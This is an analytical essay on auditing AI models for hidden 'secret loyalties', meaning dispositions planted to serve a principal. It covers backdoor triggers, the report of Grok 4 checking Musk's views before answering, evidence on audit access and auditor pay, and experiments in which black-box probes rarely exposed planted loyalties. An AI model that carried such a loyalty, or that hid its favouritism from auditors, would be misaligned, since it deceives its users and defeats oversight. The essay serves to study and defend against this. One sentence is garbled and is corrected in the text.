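# Auditing AI models for hidden loyalties with teams drawn from rival political factions

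## Secret loyalties in AI models and the idea of a rival-faction audit

A secret loyalty is a disposition that someone puts into an AI model to advance a particular actor's interests, without telling the people who use, operate or audit the model. That actor is called the principal, and could be a politician, a party, a state, a company or a single company executive.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe this worry at length in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think a secretly loyal model would most likely serve an executive at a leading AI developer. The executive could have a workforce of obedient AI systems build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on to the generation after, until a loyal model ran in a ministry or a weapons system. This would require AI well beyond what existed when they wrote. In April 2025 they thought it would still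 be very difficult to build a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed because it took so much technical work, but they expected the automation of AI research to remove that obstacle.

One possible check is a rival-faction audit, in which people named by factions with opposing interests (parties, states, competing developers) examine the model together, much as political parties send observers to watch each other at a vote count. A Republican has more reason than a Democrat to look for a hidden loyalty to Democrats, and vice versa, so a team that includes both should be less reluctant to look for either loyalty.

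### Loyalty, bias and backdoors

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) define a secret loyalty as one where a model advances a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this. A loyalty is overt if, for example, the developer publishes a rule that the model should recommend the developer's own products. Customers, journalists and regulators can at least see an overt loyalty and respond to it. Secret loyalties also differ from ordinary misalignment, where a model picks up aims that nobody chose, because they are intended and serve a specific actor.

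Political bias differs from secret loyalty, though the two can overlap. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, rank systematic ideological bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model, since standard evaluations can catch it fairly easily by asking enough political questions. A secretly loyal model might have no political bias. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* gives the example of a model that overlooks intelligence that would incriminate its principal. Such a model could still give balanced answers on tax and immigration. But Banerjee and Aarne's own example of bias is a model that an attacker has poisoned to favour the Chinese Communist Party, and an undisclosed slant of that sort also serves a particular actor.

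A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted by an attacker during training, that makes a model do a certain thing when a certain trigger appears. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. The researchers, playing the attacker, chose both the trigger and the act in advance. In *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, Joe Kwon (2026) contrasts this with a secret loyalty in the full sense, where the attacker supplies only a goal, "advance X's interests", and the model works out for itself when and how to act.

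Kwon's example of an existing detection tool is Neural Cleanse, which finds the smallest change of input that would produce each possible output. A backdoor's trigger is a shortcut to one output, so the change needed to produce that output is suspiciously small. A model that judges each situation instead of responding to a fixed trigger may leave no such shortcut. However, only a limited number of actors have the means and motive to corrupt a leading model, so an auditor can list them and test for loyalty to each in turn, whereas almost any string of characters could be a trigger. Each test takes much more work than typing in a password and watching the result, because the auditor has to distinguish steady favouritism from noise across many kinds of task.

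One reader of Kwon's post thought Kwon had overestimated how hard it is to install a goal like this. The reader argued that a large model has already learned what the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a covert sympathiser would behave, so training would only need to make the model act like one. Kwon agreed that the model would have this knowledge. He still expected that a lasting disposition to pursue someone's interests, across situations the training never covered, would take more poisoned data than a simple trigger does, though how much more is an open empirical question.

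### Two dimensions of a loyalty

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises how Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two axes. The first is activation breadth, which ranges from a loyalty that stays dormant until a trigger the attacker fixed in advance to one that has the model check every situation for a chance to help its principal. The second is the breadth of the action space, which ranges from one pre-specified act to whatever the model judges most useful.

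Suppose a foreign intelligence service has corrupted a coding assistant. If both the activation and the actions are narrow, the assistant inserts one known flaw whenever a certain contractor's name appears in a file. If only the activation is broad, it inserts the same sort of flaw wherever the code looks American. If only the actions are broad, it behaves normally until it reads a password, then does anything it predicts the service would want. If both are broad, it needs no password and follows no script. It may behave normally on ten thousand tasks because the risk of discovery outweighs the gain, then act on the next one.

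Writers disagree about how broadly to define secret loyalty. Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, excludes a model that merely drops its safeguards when it reads a password, and reserves the term for more sophisticated behaviour such as scheming on the attacker's behalf. A broader definition is more useful for thinking about audits, because a narrow loyalty can do real damage and may be the hardest kind to find by chance. It is also the kind that researchers have built. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, made what they call the first "model organisms" of secret loyalty, which are models built for study, at three model sizes. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time of their report lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for someone, but might acquire both in the near future.

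### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

The case that comes up most often is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released in July 2025. Within days, users noticed that it looked up Musk's views before answering some contentious questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking the model to say in one word whom it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. Its displayed reasoning showed that it searched X, Musk's social network, for his posts on the subject before answering "Israel". The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the same conflict and found that 54 of the 64 citations in the reply concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch reporters saw similar behaviour on immigration and abortion, according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*.

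The most obvious possible cause was the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. Willison asked Grok 4 for its prompt and got it. It included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy, but it did not mention Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and used this when asked for an opinion it did not have. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this behavior.

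xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, in a statement that Willison reproduces. Asked what it thinks, the company wrote, the model reasons that an AI has no opinions, then searches for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It had also acknowledged, as The Decoder (2025) reported, that a fix to the underlying model was still in the works, so the first remedy was an instruction laid over a habit that training had left in place.

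If xAI's account is right, this was not a secret loyalty, because nobody put it there on purpose. But that account comes from the company itself, and outsiders had little to check it against. Willison had only prompts and replies, which make it hard to tell an accident of training from an intended result. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that xAI had published no system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a leading model, while an adviser to the company said it had run tests for dangerous capabilities but gave no details of the results.

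The behaviour was also inconsistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine", and when Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", he got a long comparison with a table. Kwon and colleagues write that the model consulted Musk's views systematically on some sensitive questions, but "systematically" may be a little too strong for a pattern that a change of pronoun could disrupt. The bigger limit is that Grok 4 hid nothing. It showed its search for Musk's posts to any subscriber, which a competent attacker would be unlikely to allow. The case is good evidence that a deployed model can give one person's views special weight without any instruction to do so in its prompt, but it doesn't show how auditors would fare against a concealed loyalty.

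### What an audit can look at

An audit here is an investigation into whether a model has objectives its developer has not disclosed. How much auditors can find depends heavily on what they can access.

An auditor with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Willison and Howard had this kind of access, though they could also see a reasoning trace. An auditor with white-box access can also examine the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and record the activity inside the model as it processes a sentence. Access to training data is separate, so an auditor may have either the weights or the training documents without the other.

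The Foundation for American Innovation cites an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams to find it. The teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. Lamerton and Roger found that black-box detection improved when auditors knew who the principal was, but stayed low. Monitoring the training data reliably identified poisoned samples.

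Forethought would therefore give auditors the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code, its change history and other logs. Inserting a loyalty may take quite specific techniques, which are far easier to spot in the code and data than in the finished model. Ideally, independent third parties would do the audit. If a company refuses to give outsiders that much access, the fallback is an internal team with deep access and an external team with less, but then the people with the deepest access answer to the possible principal. Even with full access, outside auditors may be searching with weaker tools than those used to hide the loyalty if the leading developer has much better AI than anyone else.

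### Who has a reason to look

A law or contract could in principle give auditors access, but motive is harder to provide. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, bases its whole argument on the problem of motive.

American government offices increasingly rely on the same few commercial AI models. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, signed agreements covering ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and congressional offices largely use the same products as the public. If one of those models favoured its developer or a foreign state, the executive branch would have every incentive to find out, and it has bodies that could do the testing, among them the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But if the model favoured a president or another executive official, the people able to test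 it would be working for the official it favoured.

They would also work for the federal government, which is the companies' best customer and most powerful regulator. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department decides on export licences for chips, and the Justice Department can bring antitrust cases. The Foundation thinks no official would have to ask for anything improper, because firms in heavily regulated industries learn to guess what the regulator would like. It adds that access that lets an evaluator check a model also lets the evaluator shape it. This objection applies to any deep audit, including one by rivals.

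Its remedy is an evaluator that reports to Congress, housed either in the Government Accountability Office (the legislature's audit agency) or in a new body with similar protection from the executive. The evaluator would have statutory power to test the models that government uses, and would publish its findings where it could. The Foundation expects some developers to welcome the tests, because they could then truthfully tell an official who wants a favour that the evaluator would catch it.

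The diagnosis seems right to me-free readers of any party, but the cure only goes part of the way.

*Correction: the sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The diagnosis is persuasive, but the cure goes only part of the way."*

Changing who an auditor answers to changes which loyalties it is likely to miss. An evaluator under a legislature would have a blind spot for loyalties to the people who run the legislature. When one party holds both the presidency and Congress, an evaluator under Congress may also be no keener than an executive agency to find a loyalty to that party's leader.

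### The rival-faction proposal

Every auditor has a blind spot, so a rival-faction audit is meant to bring together people whose blind spots differ. It could take three forms.

The simplest design is one joint team. Each faction names members, who work on the same model with the same access and sign one report, with dissents if needed. Members can watch each other, which makes it harder to hide or fake a finding. But they also have to agree on what to test and what the results mean, so a faction that fears the answer can stall the audit.

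Parallel teams avoid the stalling because each faction runs its own audit, with equal access, and publishes on its own authority. But the developer then has to trust more people with its secrets, and the public may end up with two reports that contradict each other.

In the third form, the factions choose the auditors but take no part in the audit. They nominate experts or strike names from a list until they reach people neither side rejects. This method, called adversarial selection here, resembles jury selection. It probably produces the most competent team, but it loses part of the idea's appeal because a neutral expert has no special fear that the model is loyal to the other side.

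No AI audit of this kind is publicly known, in any of the three forms. The nearest published idea may be Forethought's recommendation that developers share information about their models' capabilities, uses and safeguards with several trusted groups, including legislators from all major parties. Rivals would then receive information, but they would not search a model together. The Foundation for American Innovation's evaluator would be a single body answering to one authority. Evidence on how rivals behave when they inspect something jointly has to come from other fields, chiefly elections and arms control.

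### Four conditions for exposure

Suppose a model does have a secret loyalty. For an audit to expose it, someone must suspect it and look (S), have the access that the search needs (A), use a method that can find it (M), and report what turns up (R). The chance of exposure is the product of four conditional probabilities:

P(exposure) = P(S) × P(A | S) × P(M | S, A) × P(R | S, A, M)

Each term is the chance of one step given that the earlier steps have happened, so the steps need not be independent. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

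| Audit | Looks | Has access | Method finds it | Reports | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-chosen, weak method | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.2% |
| Rival-faction, weak method | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 1.5% |
| Developer-chosen, better method | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.5% |
| Rival-faction, better method | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 38% |

In both pairs, the rival-faction audit multiplies the chance of exposure by about eight and a half. This adds 34 percentage points with the better method but little more than one with the weak method, which still leaves the loyalty unexposed more than 98 times in 100. Because the chance of exposure is a product, it can never exceed its smallest factor. A method that works 2% of the time therefore caps the whole audit at 2%, however suspicious, well-placed and outspoken the auditors are. A developer that refuses access, or a faction that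 can veto the report, can likewise bring the result close to zero on its own.

Grok 4 was easy to audit because users were curious, a cheap subscription gave them enough access, they only had to read the screen, and they posted what they saw.

The factors can also affect one another. A faction that suspects a particular principal can test for that principal by name, and Lamerton and Roger's result suggests that having a name helps the method somewhat. So the first factor may raise the third, though the low detection rates they report give no reason to expect a large improvement from black-box tests alone.

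The formula covers only disloyal models. For clean models, the audit needs a second figure, the false-alarm rate. A faction's eagerness to find loyalties to its opponents makes it a useful auditor, but may also make it quick to report loyalties that do not exist.

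## How AI auditors are chosen and paid, and what payment does to findings

An outside auditor whom the developer selects and pays has a reason to keep the developer happy. This can affect two of the four conditions for exposing a secret loyalty, namely whether anyone looks for it and whether they report what they find. As of December 2026, developers choose the auditor in all the main American arrangements and can also pay the auditor in most of them.

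### The 2026 laws

Illinois is the only state that requires an audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that from 2028, a large developer of frontier models (the most advanced ones) must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the signing. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer only has to keep a copy while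 it deploys the model and for five years afterward.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September. The law requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The company under assessment may pay them at market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example over a conflict of interest. Companies don't have to hire these organizations, whose annual reports to the state must cover their methods, governance and funding but need not include their findings.

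Senator McNerney's office, which sponsored SB 813, describes the framework as voluntary. Developers have one legal reason to volunteer. If someone sues over harm from a developer's model, an audit to the recognised standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives the developer a reason to want an audit and a stronger reason to want to pass it. The working groups that advise on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies, but the bill gives those engineers no role in the audits.

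The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell an audit of the controls that state law requires without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors with interests that would impair their independence, but doesn't treat reasonable pay for the audit as such an interest in itself. Auditors can't review their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. The law is looser about moves in the other direction, barring individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while the audit is under way. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking one for 12 months after the audit.

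The state can remove auditors from its register if they break these rules. But neither California law stops a developer from replacing an auditor because it disliked the auditor's last report.

### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee receive the findings. The accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to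 hire an external auditor by the end of the month (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company and see much of what its staff see. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also uses the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its stated criteria are that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

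Anthropic directly funds Accenture's evaluation work and was already its commercial partner. The two companies announced a deal in December 2025 and operate a business group together, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum open letter signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, asks that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition. This doesn't show that Accenture has softened any finding, and Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting aren't settled. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

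On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce's first stay will last six weeks (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that OpenAI picked credible partners but that the pilot falls short of the September pledge by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

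### Proposed independence rules and assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest proposal for protecting auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and companies would have to engage them on standardised terms, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. People moving between the industry and audit firms would face a cooling-off period. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by government, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

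Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | What it means | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly to the properties of a particular system | The peak of existing practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risk across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
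| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted and looks at more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A secret loyalty to a company's own executive involves deception by the company, or at least by the person running it. Only an AAL-4 audit is meant to rule out such deception, and nobody can yet carry one out. The levels also don't measure independence, so an auditor friendly to the company could have enough access for AAL-2 and still not look very hard.

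Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors be free from political as well as commercial influence. A party's nominee is not free from political influence, so a joint team of party nominees would break this rule. The rival-faction proposal accepts political influence and tries to balance it. The two approaches could perhaps coexist if the factions' only role were to choose the experts.

### How a paying client can get a softer audit

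The simplest mechanism is repeat business. Suppose an auditor finds something ambiguous and can write either a mild report or a severe one. Let V be the value of the future work it hopes to get from this client, r_m the chance of keeping that work after a mild report, and r_s the chance after a severe one. Let q be the chance that someone later exposes the mild report as wrong, and L the auditor's loss if they do. The mild report pays when

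(r_m − r_s) × V > q × L

In an invented example, the future work is worth $5 million, and the auditor has a 90% chance of keeping it after a mild report and a 60% chance after a severe one. The mild report is then worth an extra $1.5 million on average. If the chance of exposure is 2%, a severe report is the better financial choice only if exposure would cost the auditor more than $75 million. If the chance is 20%, that threshold falls to $7.5 million.

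The Illinois law and California's SB 813 both sensibly ban fees that depend on the result. This doesn't change the inequality, because the bans cover only this year's fee and V comes from next year's work. Reputation is supposed to supply the right-hand side, but it supplies little for secret loyalties, since a second auditor would probably miss what the first one missed, which keeps q small. Even an auditor that isn't corrupt may treat each odd result as noise and have no reason to look again.

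A developer can find a lenient auditor by shopping around, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose it can sound out five firms before signing with one, and each independently has a 30% chance of accepting some doubtful evidence. The chance that at least one would pass the model is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentator from the audit firm A-LIGN worries that firms that do the work properly will lose business to cheaper ones that don't. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Both work for firms that would gain from stricter rules for auditors, though they may still be right.

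A developer can also keep an honest auditor from finding a hidden loyalty by narrowing the scope of the audit. An Illinois auditor has to check compliance with the Illinois law, not look for a hidden principal. The four risk categories in Brundage and colleagues' proposal are misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects, and a loyalty that an executive deliberately installs fits none of them neatly. Apollo, one of four firms in a safety agreement with OpenAI, will look at whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, which might reveal some kinds of loyalty. But as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises the firms' briefs, none includes checking whether a model favours a particular person, party or state.

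Finally, the developer may control what the public learns. Apollo can publish its own conclusions about OpenAI, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo publishes, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, from candidates Apollo can suggest. It may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. An outsider would struggle to tell why something was withheld. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers should at least learn that some evidence is missing.

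A non-profit that refuses the developer's money avoids only part of this problem. It still needs the developer's permission to examine the model, and it may want permission again next year. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power between evaluators and AI companies in the absence of uniform rules. If the evaluator values continued access, then V in the inequality is the value of that access, and the rest of the reasoning stays the same.

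### Credit ratings and the change of payer at S&P

This argument about incentives needs evidence that payment changes findings, and credit ratings provide a fairly clean test. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In the older model, investors paid for ratings by subscription, but under the issuer-pays model the borrower pays.

Of the two largest American credit-rating agencies, Moody's began charging bond issuers instead of investors in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. In the years between, issuers paid for Moody's ratings while investors paid for S&P's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this gap as a natural experiment. They compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds from the 1970s, before and after S&P's change. Moody's rating of each bond could serve as a control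 for general changes in the economy or in the quality of borrowers.

While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's on average. Once issuers paid, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated where the conflict of interest was greatest, among bonds likely to bring in higher fees and bonds of lower credit quality. If S&P had merely revised its methods in 1974, there would be no obvious reason for the revision to favour lucrative customers.

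The study can't show which ratings were correct. Perhaps S&P had been too harsh before the switch because its subscribers had their own interest in caution. The study also covers only one switch by one company half a century ago. Still, S&P became more generous on the bonds where it had the most at stake, which is worrying for AI because a few very large developers would account for most of an auditor's possible income.

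### Enron and the rules that followed

The Enron case is more famous but provides weaker evidence. The energy company went bankrupt in December 2001, after it emerged that its accounts hid large debts and overstated its profits. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services. Andersen could therefore have lost consulting work as well as audit work by giving an honest opinion. But a single failure can't show how Andersen would have behaved if someone else had paid, and auditors also miss fraud for other reasons.

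Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It made an independent committee of the client's board, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. It banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made the lead partner on each audit step aside after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them. The PCAOB is the model for Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors". The company under audit still pays the auditor, as it did before the Act.

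The White House accord takes the board committee from this design but leaves out the inspector. A board committee helps when managers want to hide something from the owners, but it helps less if the model is secretly loyal to an executive who controls the board.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat requires plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a certified private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for only some of the plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

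Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned 233 of these at random to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The experiment ran for two years and changed four things for plants in the treatment group:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant had no say.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly.
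- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit and repeated some of the measurements. The auditors knew that these "back-checks" would happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

The researchers also ordered back-checks at control plants, which still used the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. Their readings clustered just below the limit. Many of the auditors may not have measured anything, since making up a plausible number cost less than taking a real reading.

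Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the standard. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from plants in the treatment group drawing more honest auditors. Pollution from those plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group, or roughly a fifth of the usual spread between plants, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

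The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because every plant in the treatment group got all three at once. The accuracy bonus came a year later, so comparing the two years hints at its effect, but other things could have changed between those years. Copying only the random assignment might bring most of the benefit or very little of it. In the inequality above, random assignment and central payment from pooled fees reduce the reward for a mild report, while back-checks raise the chance of exposure, and it's plausible that both matter.

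The back-checks are the hardest part to carry over to AI, because no instrument can measure loyalty the way a second technician's probe can re-measure emissions from the same chimney. The nearest substitute would be to occasionally give auditors a model in which researchers had planted a known loyalty, without telling them, and see whether they reported it. That would measure effort and candour only on planted cases, which may be easier than real ones. Gujarat's auditors also mostly failed to report what they could easily have measured, whereas an AI auditor may be willing to report a loyalty but unable to find it. Truthful reports had consequences in Gujarat because the regulator could order a plant to close, but an embedded evaluator reports to a company that has only promised to listen.

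### What rival factions would have to add

In Gujarat, pollution auditors became much more honest without any rival factions on their teams. Comparing a rival-faction audit with a developer-chosen one would therefore overstate the benefit of using factions, because part of the improvement would come from using auditors the developer doesn't select or pay.

In the earlier invented example, with the better method, the developer-chosen audit exposed a loyalty 4.5% of the time and the rival-faction audit 38%. Now suppose a public body assigns the auditor by lottery and pays from a common fund. The law guarantees this neutral auditor the same access the factions had, and it reports as reliably as they did, but it is a little less suspicious and looks in 70% of cases instead of 90%. The chance of exposure is then 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 30%. On these numbers, the neutral auditor achieves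 about three-quarters of the gain without factions, and the rest depends entirely on the assumption that rivals look more often.

Random assignment removes a reason for auditors to avoid finding problems, but they still need a reason to look for them. The Gujarat audit experiment had to add that incentive separately, through back-checks and bonuses, which are both difficult to reproduce in audits for hidden loyalties. Suspicion of a rival faction might provide some of the same motivation.

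The other problem with a lottery is that someone has to run it. In Gujarat, the researchers and a state regulator ran it, and neither was the polluter. If a model were loyal to a president whose appointees decided who could join the pool of auditors, even a fair draw would select only auditors they had approved. The appointees could also cut the fund or define the audit too narrowly to cover the loyalty.

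The PCAOB's history shows that these worries have some basis. Staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from current and former PCAOB employees. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating on internal training exams. Political control is more open. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, removed the PCAOB's chair in 2021, a few months after a change of president. The next chair resigned in 2025 at the request of the commission's new head, after another change of president. This doesn't prove that a president has distorted the PCAOB's judgement on any audit, and elected governments ought to have some say over regulators. But it does mean that a central body can shift an auditor's dependence from the client to whoever appoints the body.

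Rival factions could guard against this without doing the audit themselves. Each could check the list of eligible auditors, watch the draw and approve the budget for several years at a time, while neutral experts examine the model. The factions' distrust of each other would help protect the steps where the Gujarat design is weakest, and far fewer partisans would need access to a developer's secrets. However, neutral experts would be less eager than a rival to find a problem.

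The hope of repeat business can also bias auditors chosen by rival parties. If a party pays its own auditor and decides whether to nominate the same person again, the auditor has a reason to report what the party would usually like to hear, which is that the model is loyal to the party's opponents. Paying every member of a joint team from a common fund would remove the fee as a reason to please the party, but the party would still control the next nomination.

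## How rival auditors could narrow the search for a principal

A rival faction may be able to tell an auditor where to start looking. A lottery and a fixed fee can make an auditor more honest, but they don't provide this information. Democrats and Republicans in a state legislature can probably each name the officials and donors on the other side they would least like an AI model to serve. This is the strongest technical argument for a rival-faction audit, because in the one published set of audits for planted loyalties, auditors who could only question the model found nothing until they had a name.

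### What a name was worth

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger audited models that were secretly loyal to one politician. The models were meant to encourage users with extreme views to act on them when doing so would help the politician, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. When the researchers recreated those circumstances, the three main models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time, so auditors had something to find.

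The main models had 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Another 7-billion-parameter model was less selective and sometimes encouraged extremists who favoured other politicians. Three more models of that size were trained on data with a smaller share of examples of the loyalty.

The researchers tried five fixed black-box methods. They asked the model outright about its loyalty, began its answer for it, began a supposedly private scratchpad for it, removed the chat format so that it continued a text, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They ran each method's 10 prompts three times, for a total of 30 attempts per method, or 150 per model, at each level of auditor knowledge.

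At the lowest level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the next level, the auditor also knew about the idea of a secret loyalty. Other auditors were also told the activation condition (the circumstances that trigger the loyalty), the principal's name, or both. The percentages below are shares of 150 attempts.

| Model | No name, with or without the condition | Name only | Name and condition |
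|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 7 billion | 0% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| 32 billion | 0% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| 7 billion, less selective | 0% | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| 7 billion, diluted data (three models) | 0% | 0.7%, 0.7%, 0% | 4.0%, 2.0%, 0.7% |

An auditor who knew exactly what triggered the loyalty, but not whom it served, got no hits in 1,050 attempts across the seven models. An auditor who knew only the principal's name got a few, with hit rates for individual methods ranging from 0% to 17%. Asking outright worked best, with rates of 10%, 17% and 10% on the three main models, while the scratchpad method got no hits.

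Part of this advantage may come from the scoring. Lamerton and Roger told the AI judge to count an attempt only if the model revealed the politician, the condition and the behaviour together, and naming the politician in the prompt makes the first of these easier to elicit. But the untrained versions of the three main models produced no verified hits at any level, so a name in the prompt wasn't enough to produce a hit.

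Knowing the principal's name helped much less when the auditor was Petri, an AI agent that holds its own conversations with the model under test. The researchers ran Petri 20 times for each model and level of knowledge. Even when it had the name, its scores barely separated loyal models from untrained ones. When it had both the name and the condition, people who read the transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of the audits of the three main models. They also found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of the audits of the untrained 1.5-billion model, which had no loyalty. A faction testing its own theory about a named politician could therefore wrongly conclude that a clean model was loyal, unless it repeated the test with other politicians' names.

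### How many probes an audit needs

A hit rate of 5% or 10% sounds hopeless, but an auditor can try many times. If each probe has a chance p of exposing the loyalty, and the probes are independent, the chance of at least one hit in n probes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each probe has a 10% chance of a hit, 29 probes give a 95% chance of at least one. At 3%, it takes 99 probes. At 0.7%, roughly the rate for two of the diluted models, it takes about 450, which a machine can still easily run. At zero, no number of probes is enough. Having a name could therefore matter a great deal, even though the hit rates with one look poor.

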